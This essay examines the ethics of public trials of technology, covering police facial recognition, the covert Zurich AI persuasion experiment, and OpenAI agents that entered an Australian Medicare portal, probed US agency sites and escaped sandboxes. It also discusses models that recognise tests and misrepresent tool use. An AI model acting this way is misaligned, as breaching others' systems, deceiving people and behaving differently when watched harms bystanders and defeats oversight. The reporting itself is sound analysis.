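The police had good reasons to test the technology. A manufacturer's results with posed photographs are a poor guide to how well it recognises faces in a moving crowd, and Yeung and Li welcome the police's desire for their own evidence. The official who then oversaw police use of biometrics in England and Wales thought public trials could be justified if police designed them carefully and published the results for outside experts to review. The Met argued that the public expected it to use widely available technology to catch criminals. According to the Greater London Authority's *Independent panel delivers report on police's use*, the Met also acknowledged in 2019 that no specific legal framework existed.

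UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* sets out the case for the cameras by comparing them to police officers with excellent memories. Nobody would object if the police posted such officers at an event to look out for 800 wanted people, the argument goes, so a computer that does the job faster and more cheaply should be acceptable too. But the cameras take biometric measurements of everyone who walks past, which an officer does not, and their low cost makes it possible to scan far more people than a police force could by posting officers.

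Yeung and Li set out three requirements for a responsible field test, partly to guide how officials approve such tests under the European Union's AI Act:

- **Epistemic responsibility.** The test must be able to answer its question. Testers state its purpose and what would count as success beforehand, choose suitable conditions, and report errors and limits.
- **Ethical responsibility.** Testers protect participants and others from harm, and normally obtain informed consent from those who take part.
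- **Legal responsibility.** Testers establish that they have the authority to run the trial and assess its effects on privacy, equality and other rights before it begins.

None of the four trials met all three. Berlin's came closest to producing sound measurements, but the organisers did not tell volunteers that the transmitters also recorded their speed and the temperature, and other passengers could enter the scanning area without realising it. London's trials had far higher stakes and produced weaker evidence about the software.

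The requirements can also conflict, since an experiment with only willing participants cannot show how officers treat an unwilling suspect. Yeung and Li suggest testing in phases, as with new medicines, with volunteers in a controlled setting before any trial in real conditions. Under that approach, the Met would have held its volunteer trial before the first Notting Hill deployment in 2016 instead of almost three years later. It would also have needed to show that the software was good enough before officers stopped anyone because of it.

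In January 2020 the Met announced that it would use live facial recognition permanently. Yeung and Li suspect that it had called the operations trials mainly to get the public used to them, and say that it adopted the technology without mentioning its test findings. This last criticism is partly mistaken, because the Met did cite the 70% recognition rate from the trials. But it had not published what result would make it give up the technology, and without such a criterion it is hard to tell a trial from the first stage of a rollout.

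### Police use since the trials

Police in London now use the cameras routinely. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counts 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. In the same period the system falsely flagged ten people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers arrested none of the ten and did not stop four of them.

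Eight of the ten were black. If black people had made up 30% of those scanned, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about once in 600 times. The software may not be the only cause, because a watchlist with many black people on it gives black passers-by more chances of a false match, but a wrongful stop does the same harm to the person stopped whatever the cause.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which reused the 2022 footage, shows how much fairness can depend on the threshold that the police choose. At a threshold of 55 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the software recognised 89% of listed people and wrongly flagged one in 5,700 others, and the laboratory judged it fair. At a threshold of 50, false alerts differed between groups by more than chance would explain, and the worst-affected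 group had more than one false alert per 1,000 people.

The finding of fairness at 55 rests on little evidence. Even with a watchlist ten times longer, only three volunteers caused false alerts, too few to reveal any but the largest differences between groups. All three were black or Asian, which would happen by chance about one time in seven. The volunteers also walked past on sunny days and had been told not to look down at their phones. Tech Policy Press' *Why we shouldn't trust facial recognition's glowing test scores* adds that the British test data include few teenagers and no children under 12.

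The Met tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the pilot led to 173 arrests and that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. It gives no figure for similar areas without cameras, so the fall may have had other causes. V2 Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* reports one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. At the 2022 test's rate of one in 6,000, there would have been about 78. A shorter watchlist or a stricter threshold could explain the improvement. But a stricter threshold would also have missed more wanted people, and the Home Office does not say how many the cameras missed.

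The law has developed more slowly. Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* reports that in *Thompson v Met Police* (2026), the High Court examined the Met's general policy on live facial recognition and refused to consider hypothetical cases or other forces' practices. *Bridges* had dealt with wider questions, such as bias, but neither judgment sets uniform national rules.

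In November 2026 the government promised to write those rules into law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for the police and an independent oversight body. Police would have to use facial recognition proportionately and only where they believed wanted people could be present. The technology would have to pass independent tests for bias, and the new oversight body could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules.

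In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan but asks who will decide whether a particular use works well enough to be acceptable. He had seen forces use live facial recognition in different ways. By November 17 the government had not put the necessary bill before Parliament. According to Storer (2026), each force largely decided for itself how to buy, test and use AI tools.

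## AI tests on the open internet, 2024–2026

Testers on the internet can reach strangers without giving any notice, whereas the police in London at least put up signs near their cameras. Researchers from the University of Zurich gave no notice when they had AI accounts argue with members of a debate forum. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still developing got into other organisations' computer systems. One of those organisations, Australia's Medicare agency, heard about it almost three months later.

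### AI accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes someone's mind, they can award it a "delta", so researchers can see which arguments worked.

The Zurich researchers tested whether large language models could change people's views on Reddit's r/changemyview forum. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* says the experiment ran between November 2024 and March 2025 and used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies. The team posted more than 1,700 comments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. One AI system searched users' profiles so that the replies could appeal to them personally. The researchers read the replies before posting them to check that none were harmful or unethical.

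The accounts invented identities despite that check. One posed as a male rape victim and played down the trauma. Another claimed to be a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* also mentions an account that posed as a trauma counsellor.

The forum bans automated accounts and undisclosed AI, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The researchers told its moderators about the experiment afterwards, as planned, and sent them a draft of the results. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports the main finding, that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones.

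That figure is hard to interpret. The accounts could claim whatever experience suited the argument, which an honest member cannot do, so the result reflects lying as well as skill at arguing. A delta also records only what someone was prepared to say in public that day, and that person may have returned to their old opinion soon afterward.

The team also posted more comments than it needed for its main finding. Suppose that people's comments earn a delta 3% of the time and AI comments 9%, the bottom of the reported range. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

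n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.09 × 0.91)/(0.09 − 0.03)² ≈ 240

comments. The human ones were already on the site. The researchers may have wanted more AI comments to compare different versions of their system, but 1,700 is seven times 240. No published account gives the number of people who read them.

### The ethics review and the protests

The university had reviewed the study in advance. It said its ethics committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning.

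The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, described the project as "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such studies.

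Withholding the paper denies the researchers a reward for breaking the rules, but it also means the forum's members went through an experiment whose result other scientists cannot properly check.

### Whether a realistic result required deception

The researchers argued that asking for consent beforehand was impractical and that the benefits outweighed the risks, because the public needs to know how persuasive AI can be. They had a point about realism, since people who run covert influence campaigns do not label their comments, and readers may well discount a comment they know comes from a machine. Laboratory volunteers arguing about an assigned subject are also not a very good substitute for people in a real discussion.

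But this argument only justifies hiding which comments came from AI. The researchers could have asked the moderators for permission to run a month-long trial in which members who signed up knew that some replies to their posts might come from AI. Patients in drug trials similarly agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. The warning would have made people more suspicious of every reply, but the researchers could have estimated this effect by checking whether human comments earned fewer deltas than in the month before.

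The moderators might have refused permission. They wrote afterwards, "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI." A refusal would have inconvenienced the researchers, but the fact that one was likely was a poor reason not to ask.

The invented identities need a separate justification, because researchers can test whether AI argues well without having it pose as a rape victim. The identities make sense only if the question was how much a manipulator could achieve by lying. The experiment was a less realistic test of that than it looks, because a manipulator with thousands of accounts would be unlikely to have academics read each comment before posting it. A reader who had survived an assault could also have taken the false testimony seriously.

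The moderators also pointed out, according to Engadget, that OpenAI had used data from the same forum without experimenting on unwitting people. A model can write replies to old posts, and paid readers can compare them with the replies that people wrote at the time. The readers judge how persuasive a reply looks, which doesn't show whether it would change their own minds. A study that measured changes in volunteers' opinions could have filled much of that gap.

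### Facebook's experiment on 689,003 users

Facebook ran a far larger experiment of this kind in January 2012. For one week, its software left some posts with positive or negative words out of the news feeds of 689,003 users. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones.

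| | Zurich | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | One week |
| People affected | Unknown; more than 1,700 public comments | 689,003 users |
| What the testers changed | They added arguments from people who did not exist | They filtered genuine posts by emotional words |
| Claimed justification | Ethics review; consent impractical | Users had accepted the company's data policy |
| Reported effect | Three to six times more persuasive than human comments | About one fewer emotional word per 1,000 |
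| Results | Withheld | Published in a scientific journal |

The average effect on Facebook users was tiny, but an average over so many people could hide larger effects on the most vulnerable. If one user in 10,000 was in a mental crisis that week, the experiment included about 69 of them, and Facebook had no way to exclude them. The Zurich experiment probably reached fewer people but intruded more on each of them, by addressing them personally and deceiving them about who was speaking.

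Facebook treated its users' acceptance of the data policy as informed consent. The policy mentioned research only in general terms, so few users would have understood that the company might try to alter their mood, and they could not withdraw from an experiment they did not know about. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent. Still, Facebook changed its own service for its own users, whereas the Zurich team brought its accounts into a community that had prohibited them.

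### An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal

The Zurich researchers chose whose forum to enter, but when a company gives an AI agent a task and internet access, the agent itself can choose which websites to visit.

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

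| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

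(EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the prime minister's date of June 18. The time difference probably explains this, since it was between four and five in the morning in eastern Australia.)

The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI, assessing its own agent, found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or passwords, deleted anything or kept its access. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been compromised.

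Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

Nine tenths of the 92 days passed before OpenAI sent its email. For up to 54 of those days, the company apparently did not know what its agent had done, which is a different failing from knowing and keeping quiet. It then took another 29 days to write, and sent the message to an inbox for public tip-offs, where it went unread for a day and a half. The government's internal delay was much shorter, but nine days is also a long time to keep news of a breach from the officials responsible for responding.

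The delay created a separate risk, because the weakness in the portal existed before the agent found it and someone else could have found it too. Services Australia started repairs within days of reading the email, so an earlier warning could have led to a fix in June or July.

### Whether the agent was in training, testing or use

No customer was using the agent. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and EconoTimes describes a research model. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that the agent entered the portal "during a test run". The agent was therefore most likely being tested, but OpenAI's phrase could also mean that it was being trained.

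During training, software adjusts the model according to how well it does its tasks, while an evaluation only measures its performance. This difference matters to engineers but hardly to Services Australia, because in both cases a company was trying out an unfinished system that was acting on a real server.

Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, involving unreleased models in training and evaluation. In one case, agents collected public data from the US Department of Education. In another, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and posted it elsewhere online without instructions to do so. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government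 sites*, adds that the evaluation organisation Transluce accused agents that appeared to be OpenAI's of trying to hack an Education Department website. They failed, and OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the latest four "critical" yet took months to find or disclose them. Discovery was also slow in the Australian case.

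### Why a laboratory with a live connection is not closed

A benchmark can harm outsiders once the system being tested can act on other people's computers. A request from an agent in a laboratory looks much like any other request, so the server's operator cannot tell that it is part of an experiment.

The bystanders are the people who run those servers and those who depend on them, including the analysts at Services Australia who worked overnight to investigate and the researchers who use its statistics. People who have never used a computer can also be bystanders, because governments keep their medical records. Bystanders have even less warning than a pedestrian, who can see a car coming.

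Uber and Waymo limited their tests to certain streets and conditions. An instruction to research medical spending sets no such limit, so an agent that can open any public website can operate anywhere on the public internet. OpenAI restricted its agents' connections, but in September an agent in a training run got around the restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

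A large number of runs also makes rare failures likely to occur. Suppose an agent breaks into somebody else's system in one run out of 100 million. A company that makes two billion runs should expect 20 break-ins. Its engineers would need about 300 million runs in a sealed environment to have a 95% chance of seeing even one beforehand, and a break-in would have to be as likely in that environment as on the real internet.

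### The September pause and the end of live access

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, 2026 and resumed on October 1. The public learned of the pause only around September 25, hours after the company disclosed the incidents at the American agencies. OpenAI had already announced in August a two-week pause of some training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributes the August pause to an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that a coming model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

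Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October OpenAI ended internet access for frontier models in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the wider plan in November, with separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A central system can now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

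Thirty-five seconds is a quick stop, but that time is counted only from when a person or system notices the problem. In the Medicare case, noticing may have taken 54 days. A faster stop would have made no difference there, but the monitoring might have. Cutting the connection helps even if the monitoring fails, as long as the agent cannot reconnect.

OpenAI used a live connection because people want agents that can use the web, and the web changes constantly. An agent that has only practised on copies of websites will first encounter real ones later, perhaps while working for a customer. Isolation therefore postpones some of the risk. It is still worthwhile if the company finds the worst behaviour before then and gives the released agent better safeguards than the June agent had.

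### Models that recognise a test

Another drawback of isolation is that a model can detect it. When OpenAI asked its GPT-5.2 model to classify conversations as real use or evaluation, the model labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real traffic, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would resemble Volkswagen's diesel cars, which fully controlled their emissions only when they detected an emissions test. If the model could tell tests from real conversations as well as GPT-5.2 can, it would look faultless in nearly every traditional test but could still misbehave in about 95% of real conversations.

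OpenAI's figures show that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it. OpenAI also reports that models sometimes reason, in the working notes they write before an answer, about what an evaluator might like or whether misbehaviour would be caught. When testers see only good behaviour, the model may be behaving as it normally would, or it may be behaving well because it suspects a test.

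One argument for testing AI systems in public is that the tests look like real use. This argument is weak if testers can make a safe test look real too.

### Replaying past conversations

Three days before the Medicare breach, OpenAI published a method for forecasting how a new model will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes a sample of recent conversations with its current model, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and automated graders check the replies for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to see whether its forecasts were right.

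The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The users in these conversations had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated traffic as a test, nearly the same share as for real traffic.

Researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. Some became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. For these, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of the cases where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's existing tests. The existing tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 54% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

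Forecasting the actual rate is harder. Williams and colleagues measure the error as

max(predicted rate/actual rate, actual rate/predicted rate),

so a perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that is twice or half the true rate scores 2. The median error across the releases was 1.5. That would be good enough for many decisions, but the worst miss for GPT-5.4 was far larger. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, an error of about 21. (In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browsing tool to do sums while presenting this as a search.)

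The best evidence for the method is calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found it. Had the method existed at the time, OpenAI would have known about the behaviour before its customers encountered it. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers identified in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the evidence for the search amounts to little more than one success in one case.

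To find out where the large errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through the same model. The model and the users were the same, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the replay environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, which is encouraging because engineers can improve their software more easily than they can predict what people will type.

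For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the simulation with the simplest possible forecast, that every rate would stay where it had been with the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but they found no evidence that it was more accurate overall. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where rates really changed, which are the ones a company most needs to know about. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but they had updated the method after that model's release, so these were not quite forecasts of the future.

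### What a replay cannot show

As with shadow mode in a car, testers don't learn how people would have reacted to the new model's reply, because the user who wrote the message never reads it. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but a simulated user's replies are still guesses. For example, people may gradually confide more in a new model if it is more flattering than the old one, and earlier conversations with the old model will not show that change.

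Rare failures are also out of reach. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure at exactly that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. For one that occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has a chance of only

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%, of containing even a single case. The company therefore still tries to provoke rare and dangerous behaviour deliberately.

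Agents pose a further difficulty because they take actions as well as write. Replaying an agent's work with its real tools could repeat an intrusion or delete a file, which OpenAI calls potentially dangerous. The company instead uses another language model to imitate the tools. In an early version, a judge comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After engineers gave the imitating model more material, including the project's files and examples of real tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. OpenAI then used 120,000 sessions from its employees to preview how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside the company, and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

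Even a convincing simulation lacks the real systems that an AI agent would act on. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents in simulation. The bank could run 100 practice conversations in under ten minutes, and it caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers. But the paper acknowledges that the bank replaced every tool that could change something with a stand-in, so the simulations did not test side effects or the behaviour of the underlying systems. Nubank follows its simulations with live trials.

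The Medicare breach was a side effect in this sense. A simulation might have shown that the agent would try to enter a government portal, if the simulated portal gave it a reason to and the agent tried often enough for an attempt to appear in the sample. It could not have shown what was behind the real portal. Agencies could set up a copy of a portal with invented records and invite companies to test their agents on it.

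Outsiders can check some of this. When OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 with its own recent data. That is accurate enough for an independent auditor to notice a large change between two models. Outsiders have less data on agents, because the sessions OpenAI replayed came from its own staff, and an auditor would need the company's permission to see them.

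## Whether bystanders may be put at risk without their consent

A researcher who wants to try a new drug on people normally needs their consent. Uber did not need Elaine Herzberg's consent to test its self-driving car near her, nor did Starship need Emily Ackerman's for its delivery robot. Defenders of public testing can reply that drivers of ordinary cars don't ask pedestrians for consent either, and that better cars will save many pedestrians' lives. Medical researchers have argued for decades about when they may expose people to risk, and the principles they settled on are a common starting point for judging tests of AI systems.

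### The Belmont principles on a public road

*The Belmont Report* (1979), by a US national commission, sets out three of these principles. It cites the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor black men with syphilis so they could keep observing the disease.

Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. In research, this normally requires informed consent. A passenger in a test car can consent, but nobody asks pedestrians, and a four-year-old could not consent even if asked. The commission wanted researchers to choose adults as subjects before children. A company testing on public streets cannot select who is there, but it can decide where and when to test, for example by avoiding schools when children arrive and leave.

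Beneficence means avoiding harm and achieving the best possible balance of benefits over harms. The commission accepted that finding out what is harmful can expose people to harm, but it wanted researchers to impose only the risks their research required. Uber did not do this when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, which it could probably have kept on while testing its own software.

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives the benefits. The commission warned against choosing people because they are easily available. Uber moved its cars to Arizona after California revoked their registrations, so people in Tempe were exposed to those cars largely because their state had looser requirements. If the tests had led to safer cars, Californians would have benefited as much as people in Tempe.

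The Belmont Report covers research in medicine and psychology. In a footnote, the commission declined to set policy on "social experimentation", because its problems might differ substantially, and left the matter to a successor. A road test is closer to a social experiment than to a drug trial, so anyone who applies the Belmont principles to a road test has to show that they are suitable for it.

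### Why research ethics rules rarely cover company tests

The American regulations based on these principles, known as the Common Rule, appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). They normally require an institutional review board, a committee that checks how a study treats people, to approve research before it starts. But the Common Rule covers only research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise makes subject to it. Companies pay for most road tests themselves, so the rule does not directly apply to those tests, as Goedicke and colleagues point out. A company can therefore put a thousand cars on the road without a board's approval, even though a university team with a federal grant may need it to study how people react to one slow shuttle.

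The Common Rule's definitions are a further obstacle. The rule counts testing as research if it is designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a company can answer that it only wants to improve its own product. Goedicke and colleagues think that road tests meet this definition, but they leave open whether passers-by are "human subjects". A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains and uses information, for instance by changing the person's surroundings. Engineers who replay how a pedestrian crossed in front of their car come close to doing this. A cyclist who swerves around the same car outside its cameras' view supplies no information and so is not a subject, although she may be the person hurt. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* reads the definition even more narrowly and excludes people whom a participant's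 sensors happen to record.

Bringing companies under the federal research regulations would protect bystanders less than one might expect. According to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, the regulations oblige researchers to minimise risks only to their subjects, and some writers doubt that review boards should consider anyone else. "The problem is that no one is on the hook," the bioethicist Seema Shah says in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*.

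Shah chaired a panel on a proposal to infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to test vaccines. A mosquito or a sexual partner could have passed the virus from a volunteer to a pregnant woman, and Zika can cause severe brain damage in a fetus. In *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials*, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2017) argue that such third parties need especially strong protection because they usually have not consented, may not know they are exposed, and are sometimes children who cannot look after their own interests. The panel wanted to reduce the risk to third parties to nearly zero. Healthy volunteers in early drug trials accept considerably more risk. About 0.3% of them have a serious adverse event.

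The panel decided that a Zika trial could be ethical in principle but not at that time. Too little was known about how the virus spread and how long an infected person could transmit it. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, explains that it was also unclear whether the trial would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk. Members of the panel then addressed bystander risk more generally in the journal Science (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, 2018). They proposed that research funders look out for studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and ask outside experts for a public opinion on each. A company's road test has no such funder, but a state that issues testing permits could do the same.

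It makes more sense to apply the standard of nearly zero risk to the risk that the test adds than to the total risk on a street, which is hard to bring near zero because ordinary traffic already kills people.

### Why asking everyone is impossible

Suppose a fleet has 20,000 encounters a day with pedestrians who are about to cross the road. If the company spent one minute explaining the test at each encounter, it would need about 333 hours a day.

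Asking residents in advance is more practical but gives every one of them a veto. If 500 people live on a street and each has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1%. A veto is right for a patient whom a surgeon wants to cut open. If everyone on a street had one over whatever happens there, a city could hardly open a new bus route.

Medical research guidelines let a review board waive informed consent under certain conditions. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* found that every guideline it examined allowed a waiver only if the study posed no more than minimal risk. The Common Rule defines minimal risk as no greater than the risk people ordinarily meet in daily life. Crossing a road among cars is part of daily life, so a company could argue that a self-driving car poses only minimal risk if it is as safe as a human-driven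 one.

That argument is a good one if the company can show that its car is that safe. Waymo can now show this for injuries on the city streets where it has driven most. A company that is starting out does not yet have that evidence, because it is running the test partly to collect it.

### Public notice and a way around the test

Germany's federal police marked the floor of Berlin's Südkreuz station so that passengers could walk through an area without face scanning. This kind of notice comes closest to individual consent, but only if people understand it in time and can easily avoid the test. If a sign on a car is readable from 100 feet, a pedestrian has less than three seconds to read it and respond when the car approaches at 25 mph. People must also be able to avoid the test without penalty, but in London officers sometimes treated people as suspicious for turning away from the cameras.

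A company can give better notice by publishing its routes and hours and keeping to them. People who object to the testing can then take another street, unless they live on the route or use a wheelchair and have no other way with usable ramps.

Testers sometimes object that notice would spoil the result, because people behave differently around a car they know to be driverless. The Belmont commission allowed researchers to withhold information if this was truly necessary, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and there was a plan for telling people afterwards. It also warned them to distinguish disclosure that would invalidate a study from disclosure that would merely be inconvenient. By that standard, the Zurich researchers had little excuse for keeping their experiment from the Reddit forum's moderators. A company running a road test has even less, because it would be concealing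 a physical danger.

### Approval by elected authorities

Communities accept many risks collectively. A council can approve a chemical works or raise a speed limit without each resident's agreement, and residents can vote the council out. Goedicke and colleagues think that approval by public authorities can similarly substitute for the consent of the people a test car passes, provided the authorities are properly informed.

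Much depends on which authority decides. California let Cruise expand its taxi service in San Francisco despite complaints from the city's fire department and transport agency. Arizona's elected governor opened the state's roads to self-driving cars with almost no oversight. Neither decision is much evidence of what people on the affected streets would have accepted.

Elections also protect minorities poorly. Wheelchair users, for example, may be outvoted when a city votes on sidewalk robots, and children cannot vote at all. Approval is therefore better evidence of consent when the authority granting it has heard from the people most exposed and has set conditions that protect them. The authority must also be able to withdraw its approval, which requires honest reports after the test has begun, and Cruise failed to provide these.

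### The exception for emergency medical research

Doctors cannot ask an unconscious patient for consent, yet they need to find out which emergency treatments work. Since 1996, American rules have allowed trials of these treatments without consent, under what the Food and Drug Administration's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls a "narrow exception". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets out the conditions. Michigan State University's guidance for researchers, *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, sums up the idea by saying that the community in essence "consents".

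Goedicke and colleagues use the exception as a model for road tests. Some of its conditions carry over much better than others.

| Condition | Emergency trial | Road test |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The patient's life is in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | The pedestrian is in no special danger until the car arrives |
| Direct benefit | The treatment may save the patient | Meeting the car does the pedestrian no good |
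| Earlier evidence | Animal studies and other preclinical work support the treatment | Simulation and track tests can support the software |
| Community | Researchers consult its representatives and publish the plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand | A company can do the same |
| Oversight | An independent committee monitors the data | A committee could do this if the company gave it the data |
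| Afterwards | Researchers inform the patient or family, who can end participation, and publish the results | A company can publish results, but a pedestrian cannot leave a test that is still driving past the house |

A road test doesn't meet the conditions that make the exception to consent acceptable. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent because the patient would otherwise probably die or do badly, and because most patients would want the chance. Neither reason applies to a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The exception therefore can't justify putting her at risk, although following its procedures would improve any road test.

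Consultation is also weaker than a vote. The regulation obliges researchers to consult the community, but the review board makes the decision.

### The argument from lives saved

Every day, people bear the risk of other people's driving without having agreed to it. If a driverless car is no more dangerous than the car it replaces, a pedestrian seems to have little reason to object. If it is safer, keeping it off the road also does harm, because the people whom human drivers kill in the meantime did not consent to the risk either.

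*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) uses a model to compare a policy that allows driverless cars on general sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how people adopt the cars and how the cars improve. The early policy saves some lives at once and lets the cars improve sooner. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the early policy saved more lives in nearly all scenarios in the short term and in every one in the long term. Over 30 years, the difference could be hundreds of thousands of lives.

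Mark Rosekind, then head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked how many people would die while regulators waited for perfect autonomous vehicles. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes him as saying, "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect," and describes research that took up his question.

Suppose driverless cars could take over a share of a country's traffic in which human drivers kill 200 people a year. Cars that are 10% safer than those drivers would save 20 lives a year. If the country waits ten years for a nearly perfect car, 200 people die whom the imperfect one would have saved.

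Now suppose that nobody is sure how good the cars are. With probability p they are 10% safer than human drivers, and otherwise they are 50% more dangerous and kill 100 more people a year. Releasing them saves lives on average only if

20 × p > 100 × (1 − p),

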